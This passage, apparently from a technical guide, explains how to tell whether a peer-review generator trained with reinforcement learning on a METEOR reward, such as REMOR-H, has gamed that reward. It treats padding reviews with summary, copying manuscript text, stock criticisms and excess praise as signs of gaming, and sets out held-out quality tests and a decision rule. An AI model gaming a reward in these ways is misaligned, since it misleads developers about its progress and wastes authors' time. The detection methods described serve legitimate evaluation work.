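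The KL divergence from the starting model is also worth plotting. Hugging Face's software leaves the KL term out by default and doesn't log the divergence when the term is off, so a developer has to turn it on or calculate the divergence from saved copies of the model. The average divergence per token can mislead when reviews get longer. If reviews grow from 500 to 1,200 tokens while the average falls from 0.04 to 0.025, the total still rises from 20 to 30.

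### Which part of METEOR rose

When the reference is a long manuscript, a change in METEOR splits neatly into three parts:

METEOR ratio ≈ length ratio × precision ratio × order ratio

Each ratio is the trained model's value divided by the starting model's, and order means 1 − penalty. The formula has no separate term for recall because recall equals precision times the length of the review, divided by the length of the manuscript. A high length ratio means the trained model writes more, a high precision ratio means more of its words occur in the manuscript, and a high order ratio means it reuses longer phrases.

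Precision and word order have little room to rise. In the earlier 400-word example, perfect values for both would raise METEOR by only 58%. REMOR-H's average METEOR score on the ICLR papers was 2.86 times its starting model's. If the starting model's reviews resembled that example, REMOR-H's reviews must have been at least 1.8 times as long.

This split doesn't work when the reference is a human review, because both texts have similar lengths. In that case, the warning sign is recall rising while precision falls.

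### METEOR at a fixed length

A more direct test is to cut every review to the same length, say 300 words, and score it again. If METEOR doubled during training for the full reviews but hardly changed for the shortened ones, nearly all of the rise came from length.

Random passages are better than the first 300 words, which may be mostly summary. The comparison has to exclude reviews of fewer than 300 words from both models, and if many of the starting model's reviews are that short, a lower limit is better. A flat result doesn't prove gaming, since the extra words might contain good criticism.

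### Copied passages

*Newsroom* (2018), a collection of news articles and their summaries, introduced two standard measures of copying. A program goes through the summary and marks the longest runs of words that also occur in the article. Then

coverage = words in copied runs / all words in the summary

density = sum of the squared lengths of the runs / all words in the summary

A ten-word summary that copies one run of three words and one of four has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10, or 2.5.

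Coverage is of little use for reviews, because single words count as runs and an 8,000-word manuscript contains most of the words any reviewer would use. Density responds more strongly to real copying. If a 400-word review has 320 matching words and none of them are adjacent in the manuscript, its density is 0.8. If 40 of those words form one copied sentence, the density rises to 4.7. A simpler measure is the share of words in copied runs of at least eight words. The cut-off is arbitrary, but runs that long seldom match by accident.

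The program should compare the review with everything in the prompt, including any figure descriptions, not just the manuscript. Naduvilakandy and colleagues used METEOR to measure overlap with the prompt, not as a reward. When they rewarded only attention to the counsellor's question, the replies' METEOR score against that question was 48 out of 100, compared with 15 under the full reward. When they rewarded only attention to the patient's state of mind, the score against the description of that state rose from 7 to 29. The model had apparently learned to repeat whichever text it was supposed to attend to.

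Copying can make generated text more accurate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a summariser that "degenerated to copying" after training on human judgements, but whose summaries were accurate. The judges had instructions to penalise errors and redundancy but not copying. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that summarisers which copied more also scored higher for faithfulness to the source, and pointed out that such scores can't show whether a model has become better at writing faithful summaries in its own words. Likewise, a review generator that copies more will make fewer false statements about the paper, so a rise in measured accuracy doesn't rule out gaming.

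Reviewers also quote sentences to dispute them. To distinguish these quotes from padding, a developer can read the sentence after each long run of copied words and count how many of these sentences contain an objection.

### Repetition within a review

To measure repetition, a program can list every four-word sequence in a review and calculate the share that already appeared earlier in the review. For example, the REMOR-H review of the paper on saliency maps uses the phrase "other existing approaches for saliency evaluation" twice, which gives three repeated sequences.

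Longer reviews repeat more word sequences even when they aren't padded, because they mention the name of a method more often. Measuring repetition within passages of equal length corrects for this but misses a point that the policy makes on the first page and again on the third, so it helps to measure repetition across the whole review too. Neither measure detects a criticism repeated in different words.

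A low result doesn't rule out copying. The summariser from 2019 copied heavily but hardly repeated itself.

### Stock sentences

A policy can also learn a few sentences that score well for almost any paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) searched reviews for shared phrases of six to 25 words. One phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in 21.7% of the reviews that Claude wrote for 60 papers. The most common phrase in GPT-5.1's reviews appeared in 13.3% of them. In a sample of 2,000 ICLR reviews that people wrote or helped to write, no phrase appeared in more than 0.5%.

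The contrast is real but exaggerated. In a sample of 60, a phrase that occurs only once already has a share of 1.7%. The 60 reviews also came from one model with one prompt, while the ICLR reviews had many authors. In 2,000 ICLR reviews that a detector had classified as fully AI-generated, presumably written with many different models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues found that the top phrase had a share of only 0.8%. A developer should therefore compare the trained model with its own starting model on an equal number of papers. Much of the sameness may also be there before reinforcement learning, since *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports diversity scores of about 0.01 to 0.02 for fine-tuned review generators and 0.43 for human reviewers.

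Searching for exact phrases misses stock criticisms that vary in wording. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can catch some of these, but *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) warns that they may reflect style more than substance. Review length can also affect similarity scores. Baumann and colleagues found that AI-generated ICLR reviews of different papers were more similar to one another than the other reviews were, by 0.019 on a scale where 1 means identical. Among reviews of similar length, the gap was 0.009.

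*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared the criticisms themselves. A language model listed the problems each review raised, then grouped those that were the same. Reviews of the same paper shared 11% to 15% of their problems, depending on the model used, and reviews of different papers shared only 0.4% to 1.0%. If a generator's reviews of unrelated papers share much more than 1%, it is probably using stock criticisms. To see how much style affected the measure, Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews from outlines of their points. This raised the overlap by only 0.9 percentage points.

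Gusev's results also suggest using human reviews from before 2023 for comparison, because they are a safer guide to how much people repeat one another. The overlap between ICLR reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, and reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged ones.

Reading a few reviews is sometimes enough to spot generic criticisms. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) compared 32 human and GPT-4o reviews of five papers. Most of the GPT-4o reviews made very similar generic criticisms that the human reviews didn't contain.

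### Summary, praise and criticism

The last text check is to label each sentence as summary, praise, criticism, suggestion or something else. REMOR's classifiers can do part of this, but they have no summary category and will probably count a sentence that only describes the method as a comment on methods. A language model can add the missing label, provided the developer checks a sample by hand.

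Both the share and the number of sentences containing criticism are useful, since a longer review can contain more criticism even if the share falls. Counting different criticisms is better still, because a review can repeat the same objection.

A text search can reveal excessive praise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. But "not a significant contribution" also contains one of these phrases, so a developer should read some of the matches before drawing conclusions.

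### A worked case

This table shows invented averages for one model before and after training on a reward that includes METEOR. Each manuscript is 8,000 words long.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| Words per review | 400 | 900 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Penalty | 21% | 15% |
| METEOR on random 300-word passages | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Words in copied runs of eight or more | 3% | 12% |
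| Repeated four-word sequences in 300-word passages | 1% | 4% |
| Papers whose reviews contain the most common six-word phrase | 4% | 31% |
| Summary sentences | 6 of 20 | 25 of 45 |
| Praise sentences | 3 of 20 | 7 of 45 |
| Critical sentences | 5 of 20 | 6 of 45 |
| Different criticisms | 4 | 4 |

METEOR is 2.6 times as high as before. The length ratio is 2.25 and the precision and order ratios are both 1.08, so most of the rise comes from length. The score for the 300-word passages rose by only 16%, which confirms this.

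The smaller penalty means that the policy reuses longer phrases, which the copied runs explain. These runs make up about 12 words of the average review before training and 108 afterwards. This could be harmless if the policy were quoting passages to criticise them, but there is only one more critical sentence than before. Repetition has also risen in passages of equal length, so the longer reviews can't be the only cause. Nearly a third of the reviews now share a phrase, which the developer should look up. It does no harm if it is a heading such as "Strengths and weaknesses of the paper", but it could also be a stock criticism such as "more experiments would strengthen the paper".

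Of the 25 additional sentences, 19 are summary, four are praise and one is criticism. The number of different criticisms is still four, so an author has to read more than twice as much text to find them. This is very probably metric gaming, and the developer should stop the run and go back to an earlier copy. The four criticisms could still be more accurate or more important than before, which none of these measures would detect.

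Now suppose the first six rows, down to the copied runs, were the same, but the trained model's reviews had 20 critical sentences and made 11 different criticisms, often quoting the claim in dispute. Those six rows would look just as suspicious, although the policy might have learned to review more thoroughly. The evidence as a whole would no longer point to gaming, but it wouldn't establish an improvement either, because the seven new criticisms could be wrong or trivial.

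## Testing whether the reviews are better

Text checks can show that a model now writes longer or more repetitive reviews, but not whether the reviews have become more or less useful. To find that out, a developer needs to score reviews from both the starting model and the trained one on a held-out measure of quality, meaning one that wasn't used in training or in choosing the final version of the model. A second overlap score wouldn't work well, though it would be easy to compute, because overlap scores correlate poorly with people's judgments of which reviews are good.

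### Overlap scores and human ratings of reviews

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) tested automatic measures on about 180 reviews that students in a machine learning course wrote about each other's project proposals. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The researchers scored each review by comparing it with the other reviews of the same proposal, then calculated the rank correlation between scores and grades.

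| Measure | Correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 |
| GEM | 0.43 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.54 |

Xu and colleagues' own measures, GEM and GEM-S, estimate how much one review reveals about another. BLEU did no better than chance, and reviews with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to have worse grades. Perhaps thorough reviews made points that the other students had missed, which would lower those reviews' precision. BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities, fits this explanation, since its precision version had a correlation of −0.51 with the grades and its recall version had a correlation of 0.16. METEOR gives most of its weight to recall, so it might have done better than ROUGE-L, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

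*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) included METEOR in a study of comments that programmers write on changes to code. BLEU's correlation with human scores was only 0.22, and METEOR's scores for good and bad comments overlapped considerably.

Liu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluating Scientific Reviews Through Meta-reviewer’s Lens*, report "significant discrepancies with human judgments" when word-overlap or embedding scores use a single review as the reference. Their own measure, ReviewScore, uses a language model to assess each opinion in a review separately. They also built better references by combining the valuable points of several reviewers, guided by the meta-review, which sums up a paper's reviews. ReviewScore agreed with people better than the existing scores did.

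Overlap scores may do even worse at comparing two versions of one model. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement is close to zero for systems with similar scores.

None of these studies used the manuscript as the reference. The closest evidence comes from the 130 votes that REMOR-H's weights are based on, where METEOR may have predicted the winners partly because raters liked longer reviews.

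*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) introduces a more promising automatic score for review quality. On 100 conference reviews, its correlation with ratings by outsiders was between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the annotators. People wrote those reviews, and nobody had trained them to raise the score. The lowest-scoring review in the collection was "I will add it tomorrow". A review generator rarely writes anything that bad, so the score would have to distinguish between reviews that all look competent, which is harder.

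### Planted flaws

Planting a flaw in a paper gives the developer a known right answer, which ratings can't provide. The developer adds an error to a published paper, has both models review the altered version, and counts how often each one finds the error.

Biswas and colleagues used this method to compare the multi-stage system that reviewed submissions to AAAI-26 with a single-prompt baseline. A language model planted 783 flaws in papers from AAAI-25, and another model judged whether each review identified the flaw.

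| Kind of flaw | Number | Single prompt | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The same design can compare a starting model with a trained one. Because both review the same altered papers, the developer can use McNemar's test, which considers only the flaws that one model found and the other missed. Suppose that out of 200 flaws, both models find 70 and both miss 90. Of the other 40, the trained model finds 27 and the starting model finds 13. The detection rate rises from 41.5% to 48.5%. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fair evidence of an improvement.

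#### Equal numbers of criticisms

A model can find more flaws just by making more criticisms. For example, a model that picks at random from 40 stock criticisms, one of which describes the planted flaw, would find the flaw in 12.5% of papers with five criticisms per review and in half of them with 20.

This affects published comparisons. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. These are some of the results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

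| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Errors caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | 24 |

The last column nearly reverses the order. This new ranking is also unfair, because a system that puts its best comments first will catch fewer errors with each further comment. The fairest comparison gives every system the same number of attempts.

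In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models rank the passages most likely to contain an error. With a limit of three passages, GPT-5 found 19.2% of 713 planted errors, and with a limit of ten it found 39.1%. DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4 tied at 16.3% with three passages, but with ten DeepSeek Reasoner found 35.2% and Grok 4 found 23.4%. Because the limit can affect how models compare, a developer should choose it before seeing the results, or report results for several limits. For full reviews, the developer could count only the five criticisms that the model ranks as most important.

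#### False alarms

Litvak did not count how many of the other criticisms were wrong, and neither did *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, where the best system found 71.6% of planted errors. The latter study did examine 283 comments that online users of one of its systems voted down. A language model classified 39% of these as false alarms and another 17% as trivial.

Experts have to check a random sample of each model's criticisms to count false alarms properly. Reviews of the unaltered papers help too, because a model that reports the planted flaw there is probably guessing. *Beyond Imitation* also used unaltered papers to check the automatic judge, which correctly reported no detection in 99.9% of those cases. However, the judge recognised only 86.8% of real detections, so the published detection rates may be slightly too low.

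#### Harmless edits as a control

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, instead measured whether a flaw changed the review as a whole. They made 391 flawed versions of 133 papers, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding a result that the experiments didn't support. They also made 540 versions with harmless edits such as British spelling or a different layout.

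Damaging a paper's logic changed the generated reviews no more than harmless edits did. This was true of every generator tested, including two fine-tuned on human reviews. It was also true of all three measures, which were the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, one was simulated by adding a comment about the flaw to an existing review and lowering the review's score. The test detected the difference on all three measures.

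The generators were based on older models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and the detection rates from 2026 are much more encouraging. The studies also measured different things. Biswas and colleagues count a detection when a review mentions the planted flaw in place of another criticism, but the review's number of soundness comments may not change.

The harmless edits are worth copying because they show how much reviews vary when no flaw has been added. When two versions of a paper differed only by harmless edits, just 27% of the distinct statements in DeepReviewer's two reviews appeared in both. DeepReviewer was the least stable generator, but even the most stable one reached only 57%. A developer who compares one review of the original with one review of the damaged version could easily mistake this instability for a reaction to the flaw.

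#### Limits of planted flaws

Planted errors seem easier to find than real ones. The best system in *Beyond Imitation* found more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. For papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, it raised a problem similar to the stated reason in only 26% of cases, and an exact match in 16%. Many of those papers were in mathematics and physics, which may have made the task harder for systems designed for machine learning papers.

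Omissions are also harder to notice than incorrect statements. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system found were all deletions, such as the removal of the statement that a paper reported all its measures and exclusions.

The flaws should be neither too easy nor too hard for the models to find. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that it couldn't separate the systems. For a 7-billion-parameter review generator, the flaws are more likely to be too hard. If the starting model finds 2% of them and the trained model finds 3%, the test provides very little information. Trying the flaws on the starting model before training avoids this problem.

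### Swapped papers

A planted flaw tests a review at one point. A swapped-paper test considers all its criticisms, by asking whether they fit this paper better than a similar one. The developer pairs each review with its own paper and with another on the same topic. A judge who doesn't know which paper is which then decides how many of the criticisms are true of each:

fit = share true of its own paper − share true of the similar paper

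If three of a review's four criticisms are true of the paper it reviews and one is true of the other paper, the fit is 0.5. A review that asks for more baselines, more datasets and clearer writing might score three out of four on both papers, for a fit of zero.

The test only works if the developer first removes the vocabulary each review shares with its paper. "The graph encoder needs more baselines" is false of a paper that has no graph encoder, so this stock criticism would appear specific. Replacing "graph encoder" with "method" gives a sentence that might be true of both papers. The developer should also delete summaries and replace dataset names. A model trained on METEOR uses a lot of the manuscript's vocabulary, so without these changes the test would favour it for repeating those words, even if its criticisms were generic.

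The judge can still check a specific criticism against both papers after it is masked. For example, "Forty of the test proteins are also in the training set" becomes "Some test examples are also in the training set".

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much topic and style can raise a review's scores. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write reviews from the papers' abstracts alone, then substituted these for human reviews. Scores from a GPT-4o judge rose by 0.72 standard deviations and BERTScore by 0.84, even though Claude had seen none of the experiments.

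No one seems to have published a swapped-paper test of a trained review generator. Such a test would need human reviews as a baseline, because some good criticisms apply to many papers. For example, a reviewer is right to ask for error bars even if few papers in the field report them.

### GEM

GEM estimates how much a generated review reveals about a human review of the same paper. A language model first rewrites both reviews in a uniform style, so that phrasing matters less. A second model then calculates how probable the human review is, word by word, with and without the generated review in its prompt:

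GEM = ln P(human review, given the generated review) − ln P(human review)

If the two log-probabilities are −290 and −310, the score is 20. Part of the score comes from the topic alone, since any text about protein stability makes the words of a review on protein stability more probable. GEM-S therefore includes the paper's abstract in both prompts. If the log-probability is −296 with the abstract alone and −288 with the abstract plus the generated review, the GEM-S score is 8.

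Xu and colleagues tested the measures on 300 ICLR papers, using one human review of each paper as the candidate and two others as references. They altered the candidates in ways that should lower a score and in ways that should make no difference. The table shows how much the scores changed, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
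| **Should lower the score** | | | | |
| Delete every other sentence | −0.07 | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace with a review of the abstract | +0.02 | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| **Should make no difference** | | | | |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.03 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.12 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
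| Add meaningless sentences | −0.20 | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GEM and GEM-S fell significantly in the first three rows and did not rise in the last three. The GPT-4o judge's scores were more sensitive to missing sentences, but they also rose with rephrasing and padding. GEM-S is the safer held-out measure for a model suspected of padding, even though the judge's scores agreed slightly better with the instructor's grades.

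The padding in this test was fixed, generic sentences, but a model trained on METEOR would probably add details from the manuscript. Those details might raise GEM-S if they aren't in the abstract. In the same study, several large models beat the human reviewers on GEM and GEM-S. The human reviewers scored highest when the researchers also included in the prompt the strengths and weaknesses that the manuscript's authors had stated. This stricter version is the better test for a model that may have learned to repeat the manuscript.

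GEM compares each review with reference reviews, so a correct criticism that the human reviewers missed adds little or nothing to the score. If a language model wrote the references, GEM will give that model's reviews higher scores, so it is better to use references written before language models were in common use.

### What the reviews focus on

*Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compares what human and generated reviews focus on. A program labels each strength and weakness with a target, such as the method or the experiments, and an aspect, such as novelty or validity. The study collected 3,689 of these points for 685 rejected ICLR papers. It deliberately did not assess whether the points were correct.

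*Beyond Imitation* applied the method to newer systems and measured their distance from human reviewers using KL divergence. The table shows those distances alongside the results on withdrawn papers.

| System | Distance from human focus | Withdrawn papers where it raised a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review | 0.121 | 5% |
| AgentReview | 0.178 | 18% |
| Multi-Layered Review | 0.240 | 26% |
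| AI Reviewer | 0.266 | 14% |

Of the four systems, the one whose focus was most like that of human reviewers found the fewest errors, and the one that found the most had a quite different focus. Four systems built on different models can't establish a pattern, but they show that human-like focus is not a measure of quality. Focus is more useful for describing what training changed. If a model starts making general remarks about the paper in place of comments on validity, the developer should find out why.

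### Usefulness to authors

Authors' judgments of whether a review helped them depend on its verdict. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending acceptance. The analysis controlled for review length and for quality as rated by others. A review generator that learned to praise papers would therefore get higher ratings from authors even if its criticisms got worse.

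Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey knew which reviews came from the AI system, and answering was voluntary. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. On the more concrete question of whether the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, only 14% of committee members said yes.

Records of what authors do can also be misleading. On the website studied in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, users could mark a comment as resolved. They resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so many users were probably dismissing comments they disagreed with. A better test is to ask authors which criticisms led them to change the paper, and to check the changes in the revised manuscript.

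### A blinded comparison by experts

In the strongest test, specialists compare reviews without knowing where they came from. For each paper, the developer needs a review by the starting model, one by the trained model and one by a person. The papers must be new to both models, and the raters shouldn't have written them. All the reviews need the same format, with ratings and recommendations removed, so that raters can't tell which one a person wrote.

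Raters should judge correctness and usefulness separately. In the AAAI-26 survey, respondents thought the AI reviews were better at identifying technical errors, but also somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. One overall rating would have hidden this. Raters can first mark each criticism as right, wrong or impossible to check, and then say which review would help an editor more and which would help the author more.

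#### Length and praise

Raters may prefer a longer review even when the extra text is useless. In an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, padding reviews raised their ratings by 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and still raised them by 0.39 points among the more senior people who oversee those reviewers.

One way to keep length from swaying the raters is to limit both models to five criticisms and 400 words. This might handicap a trained model that has learned to write at length, so the developer can run a second comparison without these limits. If the trained model wins only the second comparison, the raters may have preferred its reviews because they were longer, or the model may have needed the space to make good points. The marks for correctness and a count of different criticisms help the developer tell which.

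The developer can also delete praise from all the reviews for the main comparison, since an editor or author mostly needs the criticisms.

#### How many pairs

Suppose the raters would prefer the trained model's review 60% of the time in the long run. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the number of pairs has to be

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

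The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Smaller preferences take more pairs to detect, about 783 for 55% compared with 47 for 70%. If raters call a fifth of the pairs ties, the developer needs about 243 pairs to get 194 decisions.

Each pair should come from a different paper. Having several raters judge the same pair makes that judgement more reliable but doesn't add to the number of pairs. The added reliability helps because the raters in Goldberg and colleagues' study disagreed 28% to 32% of the time.

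Published comparisons are often much smaller, such as the 20 or so per system that Su and colleagues appear to have used. With 20 pairs, a model has to win at least 15 for the result to be significant, and a model that wins 60% of the time in the long run would reach that in only about one test in eight.

A test of the right size would take many hours of work but is possible. Three reviews for each of 194 papers, with five criticisms per review, would contain 2,910 criticisms. Checking them would take about 460 hours at the pace of the 45 scientists who rated criticisms for Kim, Yoon and colleagues, almost exactly the time that study needed.

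### A decision rule

A developer can reasonably conclude that a model has gamed its reward if three conditions hold on papers it didn't train on:

1. The trained score is higher than the starting model's.
2. A held-out measure of quality is flat or lower.
3. A cheap feature, such as length or copying, accounts for the gain in the trained score.

If the first condition fails, there is no gain to explain. The reward may have been too noisy to learn from, or the KL term too strong. The reviews may still have got worse, but not through metric gaming.

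If the second fails because the held-out measure rose, the reviews have probably improved. Padding may still account for some of the gain in the trained score, and the developer can try to remove it without losing the improvement. The conclusion that the reviews improved assumes that the held-out measure doesn't also reward padding, as the second model judge that Zeng and colleagues used for ReviewRL might.

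The lack of a significant difference is not enough to call a result flat, because a small test can miss a real preference. If the trained model wins exactly half of 50 pairs, the margin of error is 14 points either way, so a true preference of 60% remains quite possible. With the same even split over 194 pairs, the margin is 7 points, which makes a 60% preference unlikely.

If only the third condition fails, the score has risen without a visible gain in quality or an obvious shortcut. The policy may have learned a trick that nobody has thought to count, and the best way to find it is to read early and late reviews side by side. The reviews may also have improved in a way that the held-out measure misses. For example, a planted-flaw test wouldn't detect better comments on novelty.

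REMOR-H meets the first condition, since its METEOR score on the ACL and NeurIPS papers was more than three times its starting model's. It probably also meets the third, because much of that gain seems to come from longer reviews.

There isn't enough evidence to tell whether the second condition is met. Wu and colleagues describe REMOR's reviews as better aligned with human preferences, but they base this on the reward, and nobody has published a blinded comparison of REMOR-H with its starting model. The share of critical sentences fell on the ICLR papers. This score was almost held out, because criticism had so little weight in REMOR-H's reward, but it is too crude to settle the question.

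By this rule, metric gaming is the most likely explanation for REMOR-H's gain, but it is unproven. Counting the words in the two models' reviews would take minutes and could nearly settle whether the third condition holds. Testing the second would require comparing about 200 pairs.
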